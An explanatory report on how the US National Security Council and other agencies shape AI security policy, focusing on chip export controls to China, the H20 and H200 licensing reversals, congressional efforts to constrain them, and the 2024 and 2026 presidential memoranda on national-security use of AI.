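# US National Security Council measures on AI and the competition with China for frontier AI

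## Who makes US security policy on AI, and with what powers

Since 2022 the US government has treated the most capable artificial intelligence as a matter of national security and tried to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones in building it. Officials have restricted the sale of AI chips to China, told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, arranged to test new models before release, and made agreements with the companies that build them. Much of this work has passed through the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum and staff for coordinating security policy across departments. These measures rest on the claims that the United States leads in frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and that the government can protect that lead.

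The National Security Council (NSC) advises the president and coordinates the departments. Some departments can fine a chip maker, refuse an export licence or hold back a model, but the NSC cannot.

### The National Security Council

Congress created the National Security Council in the National Security Act of 1947. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) describes how Franklin Roosevelt relied on informal advisers and overlapping committees during the Second World War. By 1945, few people in Washington thought that system would work in peacetime. Kelly Adams-Smith, a deputy executive secretary of the council from 2011 to 2013, says lawmakers had two failures in mind. They believed that better information sharing might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Harry Truman had known nothing about the atomic bomb project while he was vice president.

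Under section 3021 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the council's main functions are to advise the president on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy, to weigh the country's commitments and risks against its military power, and to recommend policy on matters that several departments share. In 2018 Congress added the task of coordinating responses to foreign influence campaigns and, for that task alone, specified that the council do so "without assuming operational authority". The general rule that NSC staff do not run operations came out of the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, in which members of the staff secretly arranged arms sales to Iran. The statute gives the council no authority over private companies.

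By law, the members of the National Security Council are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the director of the White House pandemic office. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a White House memorandum Donald Trump issued on his first day back in office, added the attorney general, the interior secretary, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. The commerce secretary is on neither list, which is odd for AI policy, since the Commerce Department writes the chip export rules and houses the government's main civilian AI testing body. The national security adviser may still call any senior official to a meeting.

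Most of the work happens below the full council. NSC staff chair policy coordination committees, where officials at about assistant-secretary rank draft options. A committee of deputies reviews those options and passes the harder questions to the Principals Committee, which is made up of Cabinet members. The national security adviser chairs that committee. It can settle a question if every voting principal agrees or abstains and the question does not need the president's attention. Other questions go to the full council, and the president decides. The adviser, who sets the agenda, needs no Senate confirmation and does not routinely testify to Congress.

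### Orders, memoranda and regulations

A president's decision usually reaches the departments as an executive order or a memorandum, and in law the two hardly differ. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title, and that both kinds stay in force under the next president until somebody changes them. But executive orders go into the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, while a memorandum need appear there only if the president finds that it has "general applicability and legal effect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Presidents keep many of their national security memoranda classified for years or decades. Each administration also renames the series. Joe Biden signed National Security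 Memoranda (NSMs), and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs).

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that either document must rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Both mostly instruct the president's own officials, and they affect companies indirectly by changing how those officials apply the law.

A regulation, by contrast, binds private parties directly. An agency writes it under a statute, which for chip exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

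Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI with a signature on 20 January 2025, but Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, took longer to undo because it was a regulation. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it, but formally removed most of it only in November 2026, through another rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts of the old guidance still held.

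An NSC official who wants fewer chips to reach China has to persuade the Commerce Department to write a rule, or persuade the president to tell the department to write one.

### The council under Biden and Trump

Most NSC policy staff are career officials on loan from the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) puts their number at 222 at the peak under Barack Obama, about 119 late in Trump's first term and 186 at the end of Biden's. Congress has capped the professional staff at 200 since the Obama years.

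Under Biden, the council was closely involved in AI policy. It had a directorate for technology and national security, which worked on the chip controls. Biden's 2023 executive order also made his national security adviser jointly responsible for preparing a memorandum on AI and national security.

The second Trump administration dismantled much of this. On its third day, the White House told 160 officials on loan to the council to leave. In April 2025 it dismissed the council's senior director for technology, whom Trump's team had appointed, and the director of the National Security Agency. In May it removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan to halve the council's staff of about 350 and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments; an official involved called the NSC "the ultimate Deep State".

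Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts on the council by June 2025. A source in Central Florida Public Media's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) expected the council to be about as large as at the end of Trump's first term, which by Curlee's figures would mean more than twice as many. Part of the gap may arise because some totals include records staff and the White House Situation Room and others leave them out. Curlee is also not a neutral source. She was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the end of Biden's term and in the first days of Trump's second, and the White House removed her in the same April purge. Later that year, *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reported that the council was hiring again.

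Secretary of State Marco Rubio succeeded Waltz as acting adviser. Trump formally appointed him on 22 September 2026, according to *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026), and Rubio became the second person, after Henry Kissinger, to hold both posts at once. Adams-Smith objects that nobody can be an honest broker among departments while running one of them. Senior officials have replied that Cabinet members who get along need little coordinating. Curlee answers that the important meetings were those below Cabinet level, which never regained their normal rhythm. Her examples of tariffs, Venezuela and the war with Iran are fair evidence that coordination broke down, but none of them concerns chips or AI models, and the NSC did help to write the November 2026 rule on renting AI chips abroad.

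Much of the coordination on AI had by then moved elsewhere in the White House. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, coordinated the departments for eight months of 2026, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy After Staff Upheavals*. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar" to lead a new White House task force, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. On 6 November, Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026) reported in *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* that Miller had taken over from Wiles. Miller had been homeland security adviser, and Curlee writes that in early 2025 the NSC's regional directors could not restart their interagency meetings without his personal approval.

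### Which agency does what

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, illustrates the division of labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks the order into nine tasks. The NSC has a part in one of them, defending civilian federal networks, which another agency leads. The table also includes tasks from NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed three days later, and from the agencies' standing duties.

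| Body | Where it sits | Job in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | White House | Coordinates departments and prepares the president's decisions |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Writes and enforces export controls, decides on licences, publishes the Entity List |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 | Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Tests AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers |
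| National Security Agency (NSA) and its AI Security Center | Defense Department | Leads classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decides which are "covered frontier models"; the center helps companies secure data centres and AI technology |
| Energy Department | Cabinet department | Works with companies on the security of data centres and AI technology; advises on export licences |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Leads a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws and a voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models |
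| Director of national intelligence | Head of the intelligence agencies | Shares the work on data-centre security; since October 2026 the office-holder is also AI czar |
| President's science adviser | White House | Takes part in designing the model tests and disclosure scheme; advises on data-centre security |

Many of the bodies listed work on testing, which is voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part. BIS holds most of the power to compel, and it uses that power mainly through controls on hardware.

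### Why chips, and how the controls work

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

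6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

An H100, a chip that the Californian company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can in theory do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Training the model would take a single H100 some 9,600 years, or 40,000 of them about three months. The developer then needs more chips to serve the finished model to users and to run experiments for the next one. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, but they do so for everyone who learns of them, including the developers with the most chips.

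Few companies can supply the hardware for frontier AI training. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for it outside China, and Google and AMD design some of the others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier. The United States can control exports of chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

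An export licence is government permission for a transaction. The seller looks up the chip's classification (3A090 for the most powerful AI chips) and checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments and then grants the licence, often with conditions, or refuses it. BIS announces in advance how it will approach each type of application. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while "case-by-case review" gives officials wide discretion. Licence requirements can also apply after the first sale, so a buyer in a third country may need a licence to ship the chip on to China.

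BIS uses the Entity List to restrict exports to specific foreign companies, laboratories and other organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation controlled US technology and, in many cases, ordinary items that would otherwise need none. A committee of officials from several departments adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. BIS put Huawei on the list in 2019.

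To say which chips count as advanced, BIS needs a number. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H100,

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules use the figure without sparsity, which is half as large. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. TPP can also be added up across a data centre. The November 2026 rule, for example, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. TPP does not measure memory speed, and a chip with modest TPP and fast memory can still be very good at running a trained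 model.

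## Controls on selling AI chips to China

For decades, US export policy let China buy good computer chips as long as they were not the newest. Joe Biden's national security adviser announced the end of that policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

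A sliding scale means officials raise the legal limit whenever a new generation of chips comes out. The best chip China can legally buy then improves about as fast as everyone else's but stays a few years behind. If the aim is the largest possible lead, officials leave the limit unchanged, and the gap grows with every generation. Sullivan was talking about chips and made no promise about how far ahead American AI models would be. He also cited the sanctions on Russia earlier that year as evidence that export controls could gradually weaken an adversary as well as deny it technology.

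Sullivan says in *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk interview about his years in office, that he regarded designing China strategy as his own job. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that Washington had long seen China as a copycat a few steps behind in the same race and had assumed that the American lead would last.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

In late August 2022, the export-control agency BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. On 7 October, BIS published a general rule requiring a licence for any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS evidently chose these thresholds to cover the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rule also restricted exports of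 the machines China needs to make its own advanced chips.

The rule included link speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But it restricted only chips that reached both the link-speed and processing-performance thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying below one of them. Nvidia slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with the full total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

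DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers partly made up for the slower links between these chips by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. V3 and its successor R1 drew wide attention in January 2025. They are better evidence that the 2022 rule was wrong to limit the speed of links between chips than that export controls had failed, which many commentators took them to prove.

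In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion. A chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise assemble a powerful machine from many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the TPP limit. For chips just below these levels, the seller must notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS may object. This applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

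Nvidia's answer was the H20. It can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

So the H20 came in 32 points under one limit and 0.3 under another, and Nvidia could sell it without asking or telling anybody.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Position under the rules |
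|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### Why the H20 was still worth buying

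An H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 and is better for training a large model by roughly that factor. But when running a finished model, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token of text, and for a single user this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it for each token it writes. In theory, an H20 can do this in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in 20.9. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes the H20 only about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. The H20 therefore writes about 57 tokens a second for one user, roughly a fifth more than the H100's 48, even though it is slower at arithmetic.

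When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the model's parameters once for the whole batch, and the H100 regains its advantage. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. But the memory must also hold a record of each user's conversation. With the model loaded, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and an H100 has only 10, so a single H100 would often run out of memory before it reached its computing limit.

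The H20 handles text generation well, which has mattered more since 2024 than BIS probably expected in 2023. "Reasoning" models write long chains of working before they answer, and developers improve them by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. Much of the computation in this training is text generation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

If controls apply only to China, it can still get chips through other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a week before Biden left office, divided the world into tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with almost no limit on quantity. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year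 per buyer did not count towards the cap, and trusted data-centre companies could apply for much larger allowances if they kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries. The rule also covered the parameters of the most powerful closed models, so that nobody could get round the chip limits by copying a trained model.

Nvidia and many of the governments in the middle tier objected to the rule. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply, complaining that it created too much paperwork and insulted friendly countries. The rule's supporters were right to worry about chips being diverted through third countries, as later smuggling cases showed, but a national quota is a blunt way to prevent this. The formal repeal in November 2026 left in place the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out.

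### Reversals under Trump

Trump began by tightening controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the administration wanted to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The legal basis for this was unclear, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences.

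Beijing did not want China to depend on American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that the flaws existed, and officials then told Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Two senior Democrats used a disclosure statute to demand the reasons for the decision, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge"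 China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

BIS put the change into a rule the same week. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This raised the TPP ceiling more than fourfold, from 4,800, and looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists the conditions. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Sending the chips through an American laboratory also allowed the government to collect its 25% as a tariff when they arrived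 from Taiwan, which is easier to defend in court than a tax on exporting them to China.

By late February, Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, an enforcement official told Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still described "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were slow even though Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

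Beijing held up the sales by requiring its own import approvals. ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

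On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October and planned to sell no more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Even at $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, and H200 sales to China had brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Either much of the Hong Kong stock is unsold, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

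### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has spent the year trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons. Under the draft described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to object. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, against the White House's wishes, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years,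 according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

A bill that the president dislikes has a better chance of becoming law as part of a bill he has to sign. In June Mast filed chip-export language with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment, and in July Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Two related measures accompanied it. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China certain chip-making machines by threatening US controls on their companies' products.

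Beijing called the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American industry groups also disliked it, and told congressional leaders that a tracking requirement would convince foreign buyers not to trust US products. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), which reported the groups' warning, also notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from the lobbying.

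On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three measures needed to join the final defence bill. By then the Blackwell ban had shrunk from two years to 18 months, and the 30-day review remained for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Neither house had yet voted on the final bill.

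The ban would bind the president while it lasted. The review is likely to do less than its supporters hope. Under the arms-sales procedure it is modeled on, lawmakers who want to stop a sale must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way.

### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

The case for the controls is that compute is the one input to frontier AI that China cannot get enough of. Chinese developers have said so themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model said that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the best American models because it was trained with less compute. A month later, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's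 Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American laboratories could put much of theirs into research on the next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at best.

The heads of Chinese AI laboratories take some risk in saying they are short of good chips, because their government is urging them to be content with domestic ones. They also have reasons to exaggerate, since laboratories always want more chips and it is more comfortable to blame Washington than their own researchers. But Chinese companies' orders also suggest a shortage. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's November report on the Hong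 Kong chips. They would not spend that much on weaker cards if they had enough good chips.

According to the same report, an eight-chip H200 server was selling on the mainland's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year before. This is weaker evidence that the American controls work than it looks, because Washington had by then licensed the H200 and Beijing was keeping it out. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States still bans, sold for more than 20 million yuan.

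People can quote a price for a Blackwell server in China, which shows how much the export controls leak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. If those were all H100s, their combined processing power was about 2.2 billion TPP. Analysts put that year's legal sales of the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China, at around a million, or 2.4 billion TPP. Smuggling may therefore have supplied about as much processing power as legal H20 sales, although the true amount could be a tenth of that or double it.

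Prosecutors have caught a small part of this traffic. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators were also asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's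 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 and written by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use anywhere. It estimates that stopping smuggling, H200 sales and the renting of chips abroad would together widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that Chinese firms would get about half of their 2027 compute through those channels if they stayed open.

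The controls have therefore made compute scarce and expensive for Chinese developers but have not cut them off from it. Their models have still stayed fairly close to the American ones. In July 2026 an Anthropic executive put the gap at six to nine months, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Whether the gap would be narrower without the controls depends on how much a laboratory gains from extra chips, and Liang and Lin's testimony is better evidence of that than the testimony of anyone in Washington.

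### Do they speed up China's self-reliance?

Huang and his allies argue that the controls are self-defeating because they force every Chinese AI company to help make Huawei's chips work. If those companies can buy Nvidia chips, they will write their software for them, and Huawei will struggle to find customers. They say that banning the sales also loses the United States revenue and the leverage of being able to cut off customers who depend on its chips.

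Some events fit this well. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, made a profit in the first half of 2025 after years of losses, as its revenue grew more than fortyfold. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg reported that China was considering chip subsidies of up to $70 billion, according to Particle News' *Congress demands H200 export rationale*. By August 2026, James was arguing that domestic chips had taken over the market and that the H200 had arrived too late.

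But market share is weak evidence of competitiveness when the government keeps the competitor's chips in a Hong Kong warehouse. A better measure is how many chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were its best chip, the Ascend 910C, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500, their combined TPP would be about 2.5 billion. Nvidia shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips in the year to October 2025, each with a TPP of 36,000, for a total of about 108 billion. Huawei's output would then be about 2% of Nvidia's. Kessler had a policy to defend, and some private estimates for 2025 are as high as 800,000 Huawei chips, but even that would be only about 9% of Nvidia's total.

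Part of this output relied on silicon dies from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Huawei had used a front company to get more than 2 million of them for its AI chips before this was discovered in late 2024. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced lithography machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. Without them, each chip is slower and more wasteful to produce. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives the H20 its speed, and BIS restricted exports of it in December 2024.

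Huawei's roadmap, published in September 2025, would leave its chips at least four years behind Nvidia's. The chip planned for late 2027 has a TPP of about 16,000, roughly that of the H100 from 2022, and the one planned for late 2028 would still fall short of the Blackwell chips of 2024. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and beats Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack on total processing power, but uses about four times the electricity. China has electricity to spare, so this approach is sensible, but it requires more chips, which worsens the shortage. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If the count is right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had more processing power than all of those 910Cs combined.

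American controls probably did not cause China's drive for self-reliance either. China set up its main state fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made domestic chips a national goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan the year after, long before the rules on AI chips. The controls surely added urgency, and they gave Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. But the past two years were a fair test of the opposite policy, and Beijing did not cooperate. It told companies not to buy the H20 when Washington offered it, and let in only a small number of H200s when Washington offered those.

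In July 2026, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. This is roughly what a government would do if it wanted the benefit of American chips without depending on them. Nvidia would supply chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Huawei and Cambricon would keep the large and growing business of running models for users.

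Someone who shares Huang's view could reply that two years is too short and that Beijing had already learned from the H20 ban of April 2025 not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, and no evidence from after the ban can refute it. But if it is true, the policy is hard to rescue now, because Beijing would have to become willing to rely on American suppliers again.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it would matter if Huang is right about the effect on Chinese industry. They cover a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent American compute through US cloud companies and a strict one that closes the gaps in the controls. For each policy, Rhodium assumes either a weak or a strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

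| US compute as a multiple of Chinese firms' compute, 2030 | Weak Chinese chip production | Strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The assumptions most favourable to Huang are that Chinese chip production is certain to take off under strict controls and certain not to under looser ones. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy. If controls have a smaller effect on Chinese production, strict ones leave the United States further ahead. These are one firm's projections, and Chinese chip production is the hardest part to predict. The projections also end in 2030, after which a China with a strong chip industry would presumably keep closing the gap and could sell its chips to the rest of the world.

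## The two presidential memoranda on AI and national security

Export controls can slow Chinese developers, but the United States gains little from better models if its soldiers and intelligence analysts cannot use them. Two presidential memoranda address their use of AI. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, a leading American developer, in a dispute over contract terms.

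### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three aims: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful models for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international rules for AI. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

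Biden's memorandum warned that the American lead was not guaranteed, because competitors might soon put more into research than American companies could match without government help. Biden therefore told departments to look for ways to speed up visas for foreign AI specialists and to design new government computing facilities with frontier models in mind. He also told his chief of staff's office to help data centres and power lines get permits faster.

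Biden made the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, the government's main contact for AI companies on testing. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, provided the companies cooperated. It had to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The institute would give its results to the developer and the president's national security adviser, but the memorandum gave it no power to block a model's release.

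Some dangers are hard to test for in the open because judging a model's answers, such as its advice on building a nuclear weapon, requires secret knowledge. Biden gave the nuclear tests to the Energy Department, which looks after the country's warheads, and the tests of cyberattack skills to the National Security Agency (NSA). Each agency had 120 days to develop a way to run its tests quickly. The Energy Department had to test modified versions of a model where appropriate, since a hostile user might retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer had suppressed. The department also had to plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for a weapons programme.

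Biden also treated the AI companies as targets for foreign spies. He gave NSC staff and the director of national intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot threats to American AI developers and chip designers. The committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts", the most important of which are a model's parameters.

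### The framework of prohibited uses

The White House's companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set detailed limits on the government's own use of AI in national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. The NSC's committee of deputies had to approve the framework.

It banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also could not remove humans from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people responsible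 for the estimate.

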